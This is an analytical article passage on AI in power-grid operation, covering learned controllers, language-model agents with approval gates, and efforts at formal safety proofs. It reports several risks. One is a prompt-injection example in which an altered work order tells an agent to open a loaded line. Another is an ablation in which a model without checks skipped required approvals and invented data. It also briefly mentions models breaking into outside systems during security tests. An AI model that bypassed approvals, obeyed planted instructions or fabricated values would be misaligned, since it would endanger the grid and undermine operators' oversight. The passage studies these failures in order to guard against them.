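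The simulation has two kinds of company. Generators decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators decide how much to take on behalf of consumers. Each company tries to improve its own result, but all of them pay a penalty when production and consumption don't match. The program picks one company at a time to change its plan. That company then chooses an option a with probability

P(a) = exp(T · u(a)) / Σ exp(T · u(a′))

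where u is the benefit of an option and the sum runs over all the options the company can consider. A higher T makes the best option more likely, but poor options always keep some chance.

In the most important test, companies with AI could consider every possible plan, while the others could consider only plans close to their current one. Tapia and colleagues gave AI to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 companies of each kind and ran each case 50 times for 1,000 turns. With one or three adopters of each kind, the combined benefit rose and stayed high. With six or more, it rose faster, but more runs later fell into a much worse state and did not recover.

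Tapia and colleagues attribute this to the size of the mistakes. Suppose an aggregator takes 100 MW and can change that amount by only 5 MW at a time. Its worst error is 5 MW, which another company can easily offset. If AI lets it choose any amount from 0 to 300 MW, one bad choice could put it 200 MW off. Companies limited to 5 MW changes would need 40 turns to correct that, and another company with AI might make a second large error in the meantime.

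When they also restricted companies with AI to nearby plans, the collapses stopped. The combined benefit then settled well below the level reached with a few unrestricted adopters, but far above its level in the collapsed state. They also tested AI that made companies faster, better connected or more likely to choose the best option. None of these advantages caused a similar decline.

RAND's popular summary says that the grid's performance began to slip as more "grid operators" had AI, but the operators in the simulation are generators and aggregators, and nobody runs the network. The model has no lines that can overload, so it cannot produce a cascade. Tapia and colleagues also could not fully reproduce the earlier model on which they built theirs, and their paper has not been peer-reviewed. More importantly, the large errors come from a rule that makes companies choose bad options at random.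 Real AI systems might make such errors more rarely, or they might make the same error at the same moment, which can't happen in this model because only one company moves at a time. The result is still a reasonable argument for limiting how far any one automated decision can change output or demand.

### What transmission operators were using in 2026

The tools in control rooms leave more decisions to people than the research agents do. TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, uses a program called GridOptions that suggests several switching plans to prevent congestion (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, *GridOptions Tool*). A control-room operator decides whether to use one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) classes this as "AI-assisted full human control", the only mode the tool offers.

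Planners at two European transmission operators were evaluating Westerbeck and colleagues' program, ToOp, in May 2026. It uses a genetic algorithm instead of a trained policy, making random changes to switching plans and keeping the better ones. It saves the best plan it finds for each combination of splits, reassignments and disconnections, so planners can choose between cautious and more drastic options. The whole process takes less than 15 minutes, which leaves time for people to review the plans. They need to do this because ToOp doesn't check short circuits or dynamic stability.

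Trained agents were at an earlier stage. At a Berlin conference in September 2026, the programme of LF Energy (2026), an open-source energy group, included a demonstration of reinforcement learning agents that propose new switch positions right after a fault. The agents had learned on a test network, and the speaker presented them as decision support. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini write in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations* that one obstacle to going further is that operators cannot see why a neural network chose an action. They worked with transmission operators on RL2Grid, a new benchmark with close to 100 tasks. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) uses TenneT's data and gives an exact method for finding the best full-day switching plans under a simplified grid model. Researchers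 can use these plans to measure how far a learned agent falls short.

Switzerland's grid operator, Swissgrid, lets an AI tool activate balancing energy without approval, but the tool does not operate the grid's switches. The tool, called Optimizer, predicts how much balancing energy the grid will need, then picks and activates the cheapest offers. Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, a post on the company's website, says that the automatic version went into service between January and May 2025. Staff regularly check the results. A poor choice of offers usually costs money, and a later activation can offset it, but a wrong switching action can overload a line within moments. No transmission operator is known to let a learned agent change the grid's topology without approval.

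Swissgrid also had difficulty with human approval. When the Optimizer only made recommendations, control-room staff hardly used it, partly because doing so took too much time, and the company brought in interns to help. For switching, the time needed for approval matters little in day-ahead planning, where ToOp's 15 minutes are fast enough and a learned agent's extra speed adds little. Speed is most valuable just after a fault, when an overloaded line may have only minutes left and a person has little time to review a proposal. As a compromise, operators could study and approve a response to each likely fault in advance. A fixed program could then carry it out if the fault occurred and the grid still matched the conditions they had studied.

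## Language-model agents in the control room

The topology-control agents described above learned to operate a simulated grid by trial and error. A language-model agent is built on a general language model, like those behind chatbots, which learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Developers don't have to train it for a particular grid. They give it tools, such as a power-flow program and a database of measurements, and an operator types a request in ordinary language. *PowerDAG* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model proposes one tool call, ordinary software runs it, and the model uses the result to choose its next step.

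In an example from *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a language-model agent disconnects a line in a simulated grid, runs a power flow and finds the voltage too high at two buses. It lowers the settings of some generators, repeats the calculation and confirms that no violations remain. A reinforcement learning agent might make the same correction faster, but it could not also summarise alarms.

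The tools a language model is given matter as much as the model itself. In *RestoreBench* (2026), seven language models tried to repair 46 states of a 118-bus test grid for which the power-flow calculation had failed to find a solution. The models generally repaired more states when set up as agents with tools than when used as plain chatbots.

### Three published systems

*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) connects language models to programs for two standard studies, optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest generator settings that respect the grid's limits, and contingency analysis, which simulates outages one at a time. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) also lets the model choose corrective actions. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) presents an assistant for control-room operators and tests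 it on a model of the Greek transmission grid.

| | GridMind | Grid-Agent | Greek assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find the cheapest dispatch and the worst outages | Clear overloads, voltage violations and disconnections | Answer operators' questions and run studies |
| Tools | Seven, to solve, edit and test a grid model | Power flow, switches, batteries, load cuts | Nine, for data, alerts, grid layout, simulation and forecasts |
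| Test grids | Standard grids of up to 300 buses | Three standard grids of up to 69 buses | 35-bus model of the Greek grid |
| Success | 100% on the 118-bus grid with all six models | 100% with four models, 63% and 44% with two small ones | 93.7% of 590 runs |
| Check before an action | None, since it only changes a model; it checks the solver's results | Trial on a copy of the grid, with rollback | List of permitted tools, step limit, operator approval |

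GridMind's perfect score is for optimal power flow, where a conventional solver does the calculation and the language model mainly has to call it correctly. Contingency analysis depended more on the language model itself. Five of the models gave the same list of the five most critical lines on the 118-bus grid, with a worst overload of 137 per cent. GPT-5 Mini gave a slightly different list, with a worst overload of 165 per cent.

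A sample conversation in the paper's appendix is more worrying. GridMind is supposed to accept a solution only if generation and demand match to within 0.0001 per unit, which is 0.01 MW on the usual 100 MVA base. In the sample, it accepted a solution with a gap of 373.61 MW. The conversation gives a count of 53 generators, while the paper's list of test grids gives 54, so the total may have left out the generator that balances the system. The model warned the user about the gap but still simulated 186 outages from the same starting point. It found no overloads, although the paper's main results for this grid include one of 137 per cent. The highest loading in its detailed checks was about 4.5 per cent, so the line ratings in that run were probably far too high. The model took these results as a sign of "robust thermal margins", so an engineer would have to notice the problem.

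Grid-Agent divides the work among several agents. A planner proposes a series of actions. Its instructions are to try switching first, then batteries, and to cut load only as a last resort. Another agent carries out the plan on a copy of the grid, and a validator runs a new power flow. If the plan has not helped, the program restores the copy to its earlier state and asks for a new plan. The hardest test began with 29 violations.

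These results are harder to apply to a control room than the 100 per cent figure suggests. One permitted action is adding a battery at a chosen bus, which a planner might do over several months but an operator can't do during an emergency. Zhang, Saber and colleagues also compared the language models only with one another and left the comparison with conventional optimisation to future work, so the tests don't show that a language model was needed.

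### Checks that the language model cannot bypass

The Greek assistant has the most thorough safeguards of the three. Its language model can only request a tool or give an answer. Ordinary code checks each request against a list of permitted tools, rejects impossible dates and unknown equipment, and stops the model after five steps. The model also can't write numbers into its answers. It refers to each result by a label such as F1, and the code fills in the value, unit and time from the tool's output.

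Three of the nine tools need approval: one that simulates a line outage and two that start forecasts. None of them operates equipment. When the model requests one, the operator sees a prompt and can approve that exact request once, within five minutes by default. A different line or a second attempt needs a new approval.

Mylonas and colleagues gave the assistant 118 tasks, five times each. It failed 32 of the 590 runs, but no run broke the rules on permitted tools, step limits, approval or the source of numbers. They then removed the checks and ran the same model through the tasks three times. All 45 runs that should have needed approval went ahead without it, and the model answered all 30 requests for missing data with invented values. On ordinary requests it still picked the right tool 95.2 per cent of the time, but its success rate fell from 92.5 to 47.3 per cent, mostly because its answers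 contained unsupported numbers.

They also kept the checks and replaced the language model with a simple program that matched words in the request to tools. This program broke none of the rules and succeeded on 77.4 per cent of ordinary requests. So the language model added about 15 percentage points, partly because the program could not handle requests that needed two tools. A control room with a short list of standard questions might not need a language model.

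The approval rule held in all 180 relevant runs across four language models. If a rule holds in n independent runs, the 95 per cent lower bound on its true success rate is

0.05^(1/n)

which is 98.35 per cent for 180 runs. The test alone therefore can't rule out a failure in one of every 60 requests. A better reason for confidence is that the approval gate is ordinary code, which engineers can inspect.

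The gate can't check whether a request is sensible. In three of the failed runs, the operator asked about the loss of two lines and the model requested a simulation of only one. Because a test program played the operator, these experiments don't show how often a busy person would notice such a mistake.

### A language model that helps train another controller

A language model can also help before a controller goes into service. In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used one to train a reinforcement learning agent for topology control. The trained agent runs without the language model, so the language model can't send a wrong command to the grid.

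During training, the agent stores its past actions and learns from them repeatedly. Every 200 steps, the program picks out actions that earned a low reward and describes each situation to a small language model, which suggests a different action. Grid2Op simulates the suggestion from the same starting state, and the program stores the result alongside the original. In one example, three lines in the same corridor were at 112 to 143 per cent of their limits, and the agent had switched a line elsewhere. The language model suggested moving the most overloaded line and one other to different busbars, and this earned a higher reward.

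The safety cost at each step is

C = αv × (share of buses outside voltage limits) + αl × (share of lines overloaded)

where αv and αl are weights. A neural network called the safety critic predicts the future total of this cost, Qc. Training then penalises the policy by

max(0, Qc − ε)

where ε is the tolerated level. This discourages risky actions but doesn't block any of them.

As published, the settings would make this penalty useless. The safety critic's output always lies between 0 and 1, and ε is 1, so the penalty is always zero. The safety cost could still influence the agent indirectly, because the critics and the policy share part of their network. The weights also seem to have been swapped somewhere. Training gives voltage a weight of 0.9 and overloads 0.1, while the combined score in the evaluation does the opposite. The separate overload and voltage rates are therefore more useful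 than the combined score. These are the results on the 118-bus grid:

| Method | Steps with an overload | Steps with a voltage violation | Average steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1.03% | 4.34% | 91.9 |
| Corrections from a physics-based rule | 0.94% | 4.98% | 69.1 |
| Safety critic with earlier language-model guidance | 0.49% | 3.11% | 271.1 |
| Full method | 0.42% | 1.73% | 357.4 |

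Compared with the earlier form of language-model guidance, the new method reduced overloads by 14 per cent and voltage violations by 44 per cent. The grid survived 32 per cent longer, but that was still only 357 five-minute steps, or about 30 hours. On a smaller 36-bus grid, the physics-based rule had the fewest overloads, at 0.45 per cent of steps compared with 0.82 per cent for the full method. The average survival time printed for that grid, 1,028 steps, can't be right because the test runs were only 864 steps long. Adding the language model lengthened training from about 5 hours to 35.

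### Why Pacific Northwest adds rules of physics

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, is working with Amazon Web Services on AI tools for grid operators. According to an announcement on AZoM, a science news site, researchers will test them in the laboratory's Electricity Infrastructure Operating Center, using Amazon's cloud services. The tools are meant to help operators choose where to shut off power during a wildfire, keep power flowing during a hurricane and respond to physical or cyber attacks.

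The partners plan to use neuro-symbolic AI, which combines learned patterns with explicit knowledge of a subject. Their reason is that a language model chooses words by probability and has no built-in knowledge of how electricity behaves, so it can give a fluent answer that is physically impossible. Suppose a model recommends shutting down a 200 MW power station and replacing it with a 150 MW battery. Checking the plan against a rule that supply must equal demand would reveal the 50 MW shortfall.

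The announcement includes no results, and it doesn't make clear whether the rules can block an answer or only help the model produce one. Blocking would be safer because it could stop an impossible plan from reaching the operator. Like the safety layer in the Belgian home test, a blocking rule would still depend on accurate data about the equipment.

### Inconsistent answers and hidden instructions

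Filling in numbers from tool outputs prevents a model from inventing them, but the model can still draw the wrong conclusion from correct numbers. In the *PowerBench* (2026) tests, many failures came after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), another set of tests, found that agents differed in how well they supported their claims and in whether they stopped a study too early.

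An agent can also produce different results for the same request. In *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026), six models each attempted the same study ten times with identical inputs. Two models completed it every time, three completed it in 70 to 90 per cent of attempts, and one never did. If an agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time and its failures are independent, its chance of completing ten tasks in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. Running each study several times and comparing the answers would catch some failures, but it takes longer and misses errors that the model repeats.

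An attacker can also put instructions in text that the agent reads. A language model receives the operator's request and the contents of a document in the same form, and may not reliably tell them apart. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) gives the example of an altered work order containing an instruction to open a heavily loaded line to clear a fault code. The resulting command is correctly formatted and names a real line, so a check on format alone would accept it.

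Rafy's program simulates what each command would do to the grid and blocks it if customers would lose their connection or if a line, generator or load-shedding limit would be exceeded. The test used a 14-bus grid and 500 trials under simulated attack. In place of a language model, it used a program that generated random commands, 421 of which were unsafe. A format check stopped none of the unsafe commands, a filter for suspicious phrases stopped 211, and the simulation stopped all 421. However, the simulation used the same grid model that had defined which commands were unsafe.

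The check was much weaker when the model was wrong. It accepted 5.63 per cent of unsafe commands when the measured loads had errors of up to 20 per cent, and 30.09 per cent when the true line ratings were 20 per cent below those in the model. For example, a command that puts 90 MW on a line passes if the model lists the rating as 100 MW, even if the line can carry only 80 MW. Using 80 per cent of each listed rating would have prevented these errors, but it would also leave a fifth of the capacity unused wherever the ratings were correct.

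An agent may also go beyond its task even if no one attacks it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. These incidents did not involve grid control.

### How much authority to give

Most of these risks depend on what the agent is allowed to do with its answer. The table compares three levels of authority.

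| Authority | What the agent may do | Tasks the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Look up data and run studies on a copy of the grid | Finding measurements and alerts, routine power-flow studies |
| Recommend | Propose a command for a person to approve | Trials in planning, where engineers have time to recheck each proposal |
| Act within fixed limits | Carry out some commands without approval | Starting forecasts and simulations that don't affect equipment |

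The evidence is best for read-only work, provided that code outside the model supplies the numbers. A wrong answer can still mislead an operator, but it changes nothing by itself. Studies for new grid connections also suit read-only agents, because engineers have time to review the results. *Grid-Mind* (2026), a separate system from GridMind, runs such studies and passed 49 of its 56 regression tests.

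Grid-Agent's results justify further trials in which it only recommends actions, but its test grids are small and its validator uses the same grid model as its planner. A separate program should recheck each proposal for further outages as well as present overloads. Approval also takes time, and Swissgrid's staff hardly used their balancing tool when it only made recommendations.

None of these studies gives an agent control of real equipment, so they don't justify letting one switch lines, change generator output or shed load by itself. If an operator later allowed this, the agent would need a check like Rafy's and a limit on the size of each change. Even forecasts and simulations should have a quota, since an agent that keeps starting them could slow down the computers operators rely on. With the step limit off, the Greek assistant's model made as many as 14 tool calls in one run.

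Zhang, Saber and colleagues argue for giving language models wider authority because electric cars, extreme weather and cyberattacks create problems that need a fast and flexible response. Conventional optimisation may fail to find a solution, and it is hard to give it an operator's experience or prepare it for unforeseen events. A language model can consider maintenance reports and the needs of critical customers along with the measurements. It can also look for one action that solves several problems, and their best models cleared almost three violations per action. They think trials on a copy of the grid, with rollback, are enough to make the design suitable for critical infrastructure, though they describe their system as exploratory and not ready for production.

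Flexibility is the stronger part of this case, because a prepared list of responses can't cover every combination of failures. This is a reason to let a language model propose an unusual plan, but it also makes human review more important, since nobody has studied that plan in advance.

The argument that people are too slow applies to fewer situations. Todd Hay, a researcher at Pacific Northwest, points out that people can't keep up with data centres, whose demand can change within tens of milliseconds. Language models are too slow as well, since the fastest in Grid-Agent's tests averaged just under 6 seconds and the larger ones took more than 16. Operators often have several minutes to deal with an overloaded line, which is enough for a model to propose a plan and a person to review it. Letting a model act without approval would therefore help mainly in emergencies that last from several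 seconds to a minute or two, like the one in Spain, where a fixed rule might have been enough.

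## Britain's attempt at mathematical guarantees for grid agents

Most of the safety layers described so far check one command at a time, and most of the evidence for them comes from a limited number of simulated runs. In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. It aimed to produce controllers with a mathematical proof of safety under every condition in a stated range.

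*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original plan, aimed for a demonstration in at least one field where AI could improve on existing operations, and gave balancing electricity grids as one example. Grids fit most of the plan's criteria, because engineers understand the physics, conventional programs provide a baseline, and operators won't adopt AI that they can't rely on.

### From a model to a certified controller

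*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, names three parts that such a system needs. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof that people can audit. The programme's plan turned these into a workflow:

1. Experts and AI assistants write the model and the specification together. People review every change.
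2. A training program produces a controller. When the verifier finds a case that breaks the specification, that case becomes new training data.
3. An AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification.
4. A small, separate program checks the proof.
5. People decide whether the benefits justify deployment.
6. In service, a monitor compares incoming data with the model, and a backup controller stands ready.

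The AI that searches for the proof doesn't have to be trustworthy, because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but multiplying 83 by 97 to check the answer is easy. Similarly, a simple checker can reject a bad proof from a very complicated AI system.

The guarantee Dalrymple wanted has the form

for every condition C in the stated range: P(unsafe outcome, given C) ≤ p

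This is stricter than a limit on the average failure rate. A controller that fails only on the hottest day in every 1,000 has an average failure rate of 0.1 per cent, but it breaks the stricter rule because it is certain to fail on that day.

Dalrymple describes a backup controller that works much like Jin and colleagues' shield, except that recovery after each action has to be very likely rather than certain. The backup controller also takes over if the verifier runs out of time.

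### A proof for one feeder

A small example shows what a proof can cover. A distribution line, or feeder, supplies a village with solar panels and a large battery. The controller reads the village's net demand d and sets the battery's charging power b, both in megawatts. Negative d means that the village is exporting power, and negative b means that the battery is discharging. If the near end of the line is at nominal voltage and no reactive power flows, the voltage formula for a distribution line might become

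v² = 1 − 0.1 × (d + b)

where v is the voltage in the village as a share of nominal. The specification is that v stays between 0.95 and 1.05 for every d from −1.5 to 1.2. Without the battery, v would reach 1.072 at the highest export and 0.938 at the highest demand.

Suppose training produces a tiny neural network with two neurons:

b = 0.5 × max(0, −d − 0.5) − 0.5 × max(0, d − 0.7)

The battery absorbs half of any export above 0.5 MW and supplies half of any demand above 0.7 MW. Otherwise it does nothing. The rule changes only at d = −0.5 and d = 0.7, so the proof needs just four rows:

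| Net demand d (MW) | Battery b (MW) | Voltage v |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.50 | 1.049 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 1.025 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.964 |
| 1.2 | −0.25 | 0.951 |

v² changes linearly between neighbouring rows, so it stays within the limits if both rows do. Checking these four rows therefore covers every demand in the range, which no number of random tests could do.

However, the proof is only about the model, and the real feeder can differ from it in several ways.

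| Assumption | Example of a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Demand stays in the stated range | Demand reaches 1.6 MW | v falls to 0.941 |
| The near end is at nominal voltage | It is 2 per cent higher at full export | v rises to 1.068 |
| The battery has room to charge | It is full at full export | v rises to 1.072 |
| The battery stays connected up to 1.05 | Its relay trips at 1.04 | v jumps from 1.04 to 1.055 |

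A designer can remove some of these assumptions by using a larger battery or a more detailed model. The battery needs a power rating of at least 0.475 MW if the near end is exactly at nominal voltage, but 0.676 MW, or 42 per cent more, if that voltage can be up to 1 per cent above or below nominal. The model would also have to track the battery's stored energy, which it omits, to cover long sunny afternoons.

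A monitor could detect the first three failures from measurements of demand, near-end voltage and battery charge. A backup that cut solar output by up to 0.475 MW would handle a full battery. But the relay's wrong setting would probably stay hidden until the battery disconnected, as happened at many of the Spanish plants.

### Why Oxford wants devices to act alone

The programme's grid project was SAGEflex, at the University of Oxford. It concerns the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries that Britain expects to connect over the next decade. According to *SAGEflex*, small changes in how people use these devices could provide as much flexibility as several large power plants.

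These devices need coordination because many may respond to the same price at once. A central program could coordinate them, but it would have to read the state of millions of devices, solve a very large optimisation problem and send each device a command. Multi-agent reinforcement learning instead gives each device its own learned controller. The controllers train together in a simulator, where each one's reward can reflect its effect on the shared network. Once deployed, each controller acts independently on local readings, so owners don't have to share their data or hand control to a central operator.

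Researchers have studied learned controllers for power systems for years, but system operators haven't adopted them. In the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*, project lead Thomas Morstyn says the fundamental gap is the lack of rigorous safeguards. The project set out to write safety specifications, develop test problems of increasing difficulty, and build a software platform that could later support ARIA's workflow.

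### What GradMAP achieved with 1,000 homes

One of the project's two main outputs in 2026 was a training method. *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) tested it on a simulated 123-bus feeder with 1,000 homes, each with a battery, heat pump or small generator. Each home had its own small neural network, which set the device's power every 15 minutes using eight inputs, including price, outdoor temperature and local voltage.

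GradMAP uses the power-flow equations to calculate how a small change in each home's power would alter the voltage violations, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning treats the network as a black box and learns from the rewards it returns. The calculation is slow, so GradMAP reuses each result for 80 updates, with a penalty that keeps the controllers' outputs close to those used in the calculation. Training took 15 minutes on one workstation, three to five times faster than a version that recalculated at every update.

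GradMAP handles limits with Lagrangian relaxation. After each round of training, the program updates the penalty weight λ by

λ(new) = λ + α × average violation

where α sets the size of the adjustment. The weight keeps rising for as long as violations remain, so nobody has to guess the right value beforehand. But training stops after a fixed number of rounds, whether or not any violations are left.

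Zhou and colleagues trained the controllers on a year of data and tested them on the following January. The homes cost about 12 per cent less to run that month than with a naive baseline. That baseline was easy to beat because it left batteries idle, held rooms at a constant temperature and ran generators at full power all day. The comparison also included other learned methods but no conventional optimiser, so it is hard to say how close GradMAP came to the lowest possible cost.

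Controllers trained with and without the voltage penalty were compared on one test day. The permitted voltage range was 0.95 to 1.05 per unit on each of the feeder's three phases.

| Phase | Voltage range without the penalty | Voltage range with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9680 to 1.0810 | 0.9702 to 1.0581 |
| Second | 1.0000 to 1.0489 | 0.9950 to 1.0550 |
| Third | 0.9878 to 1.0862 | 0.9865 to 1.0595 |

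The penalty reduced the worst violation from 0.0362 to 0.0095 and raised the day's cost by 6 per cent, from $4,452 to $4,724. It also pushed the second phase, which had been within the limits, slightly above them.

The controller performed well, but it isn't proven safe. Each phase had a voltage reading outside the limits that day, which disproves any claim that the voltage always stays within them. The simulated batteries stop charging or discharging at their limits regardless of the neural network's output, but no similar mechanism protects the voltage. The tests also used the same kind of power-flow model as the training and left out limits on line current, which Zhou and colleagues consider less important on such feeders.

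Some methods aim for a formal limit on an average. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) describes controllers for a district of buildings whose average total draw from the grid must stay below a threshold. A proof of that limit would not rule out a brief overload, which can trip a line even when its hourly average is low.

### Data centres that help steady the frequency

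The project's other output concerns primary frequency response, the first automatic correction after a loss of generation. A data centre can contribute by briefly using less power. Zhou and Morstyn used reinforcement learning to set power caps across groups of GPUs, the processors that run most AI models, according to *ARIA SAGEflex*, a page from Morstyn's laboratory, PSAL Oxford. The laboratory describes this as a demonstration of potential.

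Suppose a data centre has promised to cut its power use in proportion to any drop in grid frequency, with a cut of 20 MW for a drop of 0.5 Hz. If frequency falls by 0.1 Hz, it has to use 4 MW less. It can do this by capping the power of its processors, but a cap affects only those drawing more than the cap allows. If 5,000 GPUs are drawing 900 watts each and another 5,000 are drawing 400, a cap of 700 watts on all of them saves 1 MW, all of it from the first group. The right caps therefore change with the computing work, which is a reason to use a learned controller.

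*GridFlexDC*, Oxford University Innovation's licensing page for the technology, says that grid operators require this response in less than a second and within a tight margin of error. The interruptions should be small, since Great Britain activated less than 1 per cent of the power capacity in 2024.

A separate British trial used real hardware, but the response was slower. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* reports that software from the company Emerald AI cut the demand of a 96-GPU cluster by more than a third in under a minute, without disrupting critical work. That could relieve an overloaded line. But frequency can fall too far within seconds of a large loss of generation, so a cut that takes most of a minute would come too late.

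A proof for the Oxford design would have to cover how fast and how much it responds under every permitted mix of computing work. It would also have to cover the return to normal power, because many data centres returning together could disturb the grid again.

### The turn to cybersecurity

ARIA changed the programme before any project reached a real grid. In November 2025 it stopped the machine-learning part, for which it had set aside £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected. He expected many of the abilities that a specialist team would have developed to be available soon anyway, and thought ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

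The agency then dropped its planned second phase of physical applications, which would have been the next step for projects like SAGEflex. ARIA says on the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, that first-phase projects would continue to their scheduled completion, with extensions possible for a few. The original aim was to show a safer way to deploy powerful AI than through a general chatbot. ARIA says this aim rested partly on the hope that the most dangerous models might not become openly available, which turned out to be wrong. It decided that cybersecurity was a more urgent use for tools with mathematical guarantees.

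Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as programme director, adds in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through such safeguards had become less likely. She therefore put more weight on making society resilient. ARIA has since funded eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Grids could still benefit, because many of their control connections now run over the internet. Dalrymple suggested protecting those connections with a formally verified firewall.

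These reasons don't include a finding that grid controllers can't be made safe. The revised plan still lists energy dispatch and transmission planning among possible later uses and describes a certified combination of main controller, monitor and backup. But the cancelled phase might have shown whether a grid company would use such a system and what it would cost. The programme is due to end in late 2027, so another funder may have to answer those questions.

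### The case for proof and the objections

The strongest argument for proof is that serious failures are too rare to measure by testing. Dalrymple points to nuclear standards, which often require less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dangerous failure per year. To support that figure with 95 per cent confidence from operating experience alone, a controller would need this many years without a failure:

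ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000

A simulator can run 30,000 years quickly, but the result then depends on the simulator's model, just as a proof does.

This also answers part of the objection that models of whole grids are incomplete. A missing relay setting undermines a simulated test as much as it undermines a proof. Proofs can't replace tests on real equipment, which can reveal such errors, as the Belgian home test did with its batteries. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an outside survey, says the approach requires its developers to "solve ontology", or decide what kinds of things the model has to contain.

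Dalrymple replies that nobody should try to settle that list in advance. He wanted a common language in which experts and AI could keep extending the model, for example when households install new solar panels. The language would also represent an unknown value as a range without probabilities, as with the near-end voltage in the feeder example. Neither measure would help with an unrecorded relay setting, which monitoring may reveal only after the relay trips.

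A specification can also be wrong even if the model is right. The original plan gives an example specification that limits the chance of harming anyone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. A controller that never acts would always pass, even while an overload spread into a blackout, but a controller might fail if it saved a million customers by cutting off a thousand who would otherwise have kept their power.

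Dalrymple planned to specify success at the task as well as safety, which would rule out the idle controller. Deciding whose power to cut is a question of values, so he and Ammann want affected groups to help set the acceptable risks. Ammann accepts that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions. She wants tools that show reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions. Reviewers can examine a written specification more easily than a reward that a neural network has absorbed during training.

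The computing needed for a proof is probably the hardest obstacle for a large grid. The feeder's two neurons divided the demand range into three parts. A network the size of one GradMAP controller, with eight inputs and 16 such neurons, could have up to 39,203 regions to check. If a proof had to consider every combination for 1,000 controllers, the number of cases could be about 4,600 digits long. GradMAP's neurons respond smoothly, so a real proof would need a different method, but it would face a similar problem. Ammann acknowledges that directly proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable".

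One answer is to divide the proof in two, which takes much less work. A verifier could check the 1,000 controllers separately, about 39 million regions in all, and show that each device's power stays within a certain band. A second proof would then show that the feeder can handle any combination of power levels within those bands. Because the second proof has to cover the case where every device is at its worst limit at once, this approach may rule out useful actions.

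Ammann's main reply is to train a second neural network as a certificate, such as the steadily falling quantity in a Lyapunov proof. The checker then needs to examine only one step from each state instead of every possible future. Kushwaha and Biron's warning about approximate Lyapunov functions applies too, but a sound checker would reject a flawed certificate, leaving the designer with no proof instead of a false one.

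The program can also leave most of the proof until the controller is running and check only the next action. Each calculation is then smaller but has to finish before the action is due. If the check often runs out of time, the backup controller will run the grid for much of the day.

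## Rules and assurance practice for AI in grid operation

No grid company has a mathematical proof that covers a learned controller on its whole network. A company that wants to use such a controller has to rely on tests, limits on its authority and a fallback that works without it.

It should also check whether it needs a learned controller. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises operators to consider established technology first. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other agencies, including those of Britain, Germany and Australia. Operational technology means the programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026), a planning guide for utilities, cites a finding that 95 per cent of organisations report little or no measurable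 return on AI investments. That figure covers many industries, but the Belgian home test also found that fixed rules were cheaper to run than a reinforcement learning program.

### From recorded data to live control

No law prescribes the six stages below. The first three roughly follow CISA's advice to start on test systems, move to realistic equipment that isn't in service, and only then test in live operation. The last three introduce live operation gradually.

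| Stage | Evidence needed to go on | What sends the controller back |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | Sensible commands over at least a year of data kept out of training | Commands outside the limits, or data that leaves out conditions the site will face |
| Simulation with rare faults | Acceptable results for every fault on an agreed list, including failed sensors and wrong equipment data | A harmful result, or one that nobody can explain |
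| Real control hardware | Commands and handovers that finish in time, even when messages get lost | A missed deadline, or equipment that behaves differently from the simulator |
| Silent running | Live data from every season, with each serious disagreement explained | Readings unlike the training data |
| Advice only | Staff who use the advice and reject wrong advice | Staff who approve errors, or who ignore the tool |
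| Action within fixed limits | No breaches, and a fallback that passes regular tests | A breach, a failed handover or an untested software change |

Replaying a recording takes little effort and catches obvious mistakes, but the recorded data don't change in response to the controller's actions. If the controller would have discharged the battery at noon, every later charge reading in the recording is wrong, and the team has to recalculate those readings with a model. The team also needs fresh data for the final check, because a year of data it has used to correct ten versions of the controller is no longer unseen.

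Simulation can test a controller against faults that a site rarely experiences, but only if someone has programmed them in. The simulated faults should therefore include equipment that does not meet its specification, such as relays that trip early and batteries that stop discharging at 10 per cent charge.

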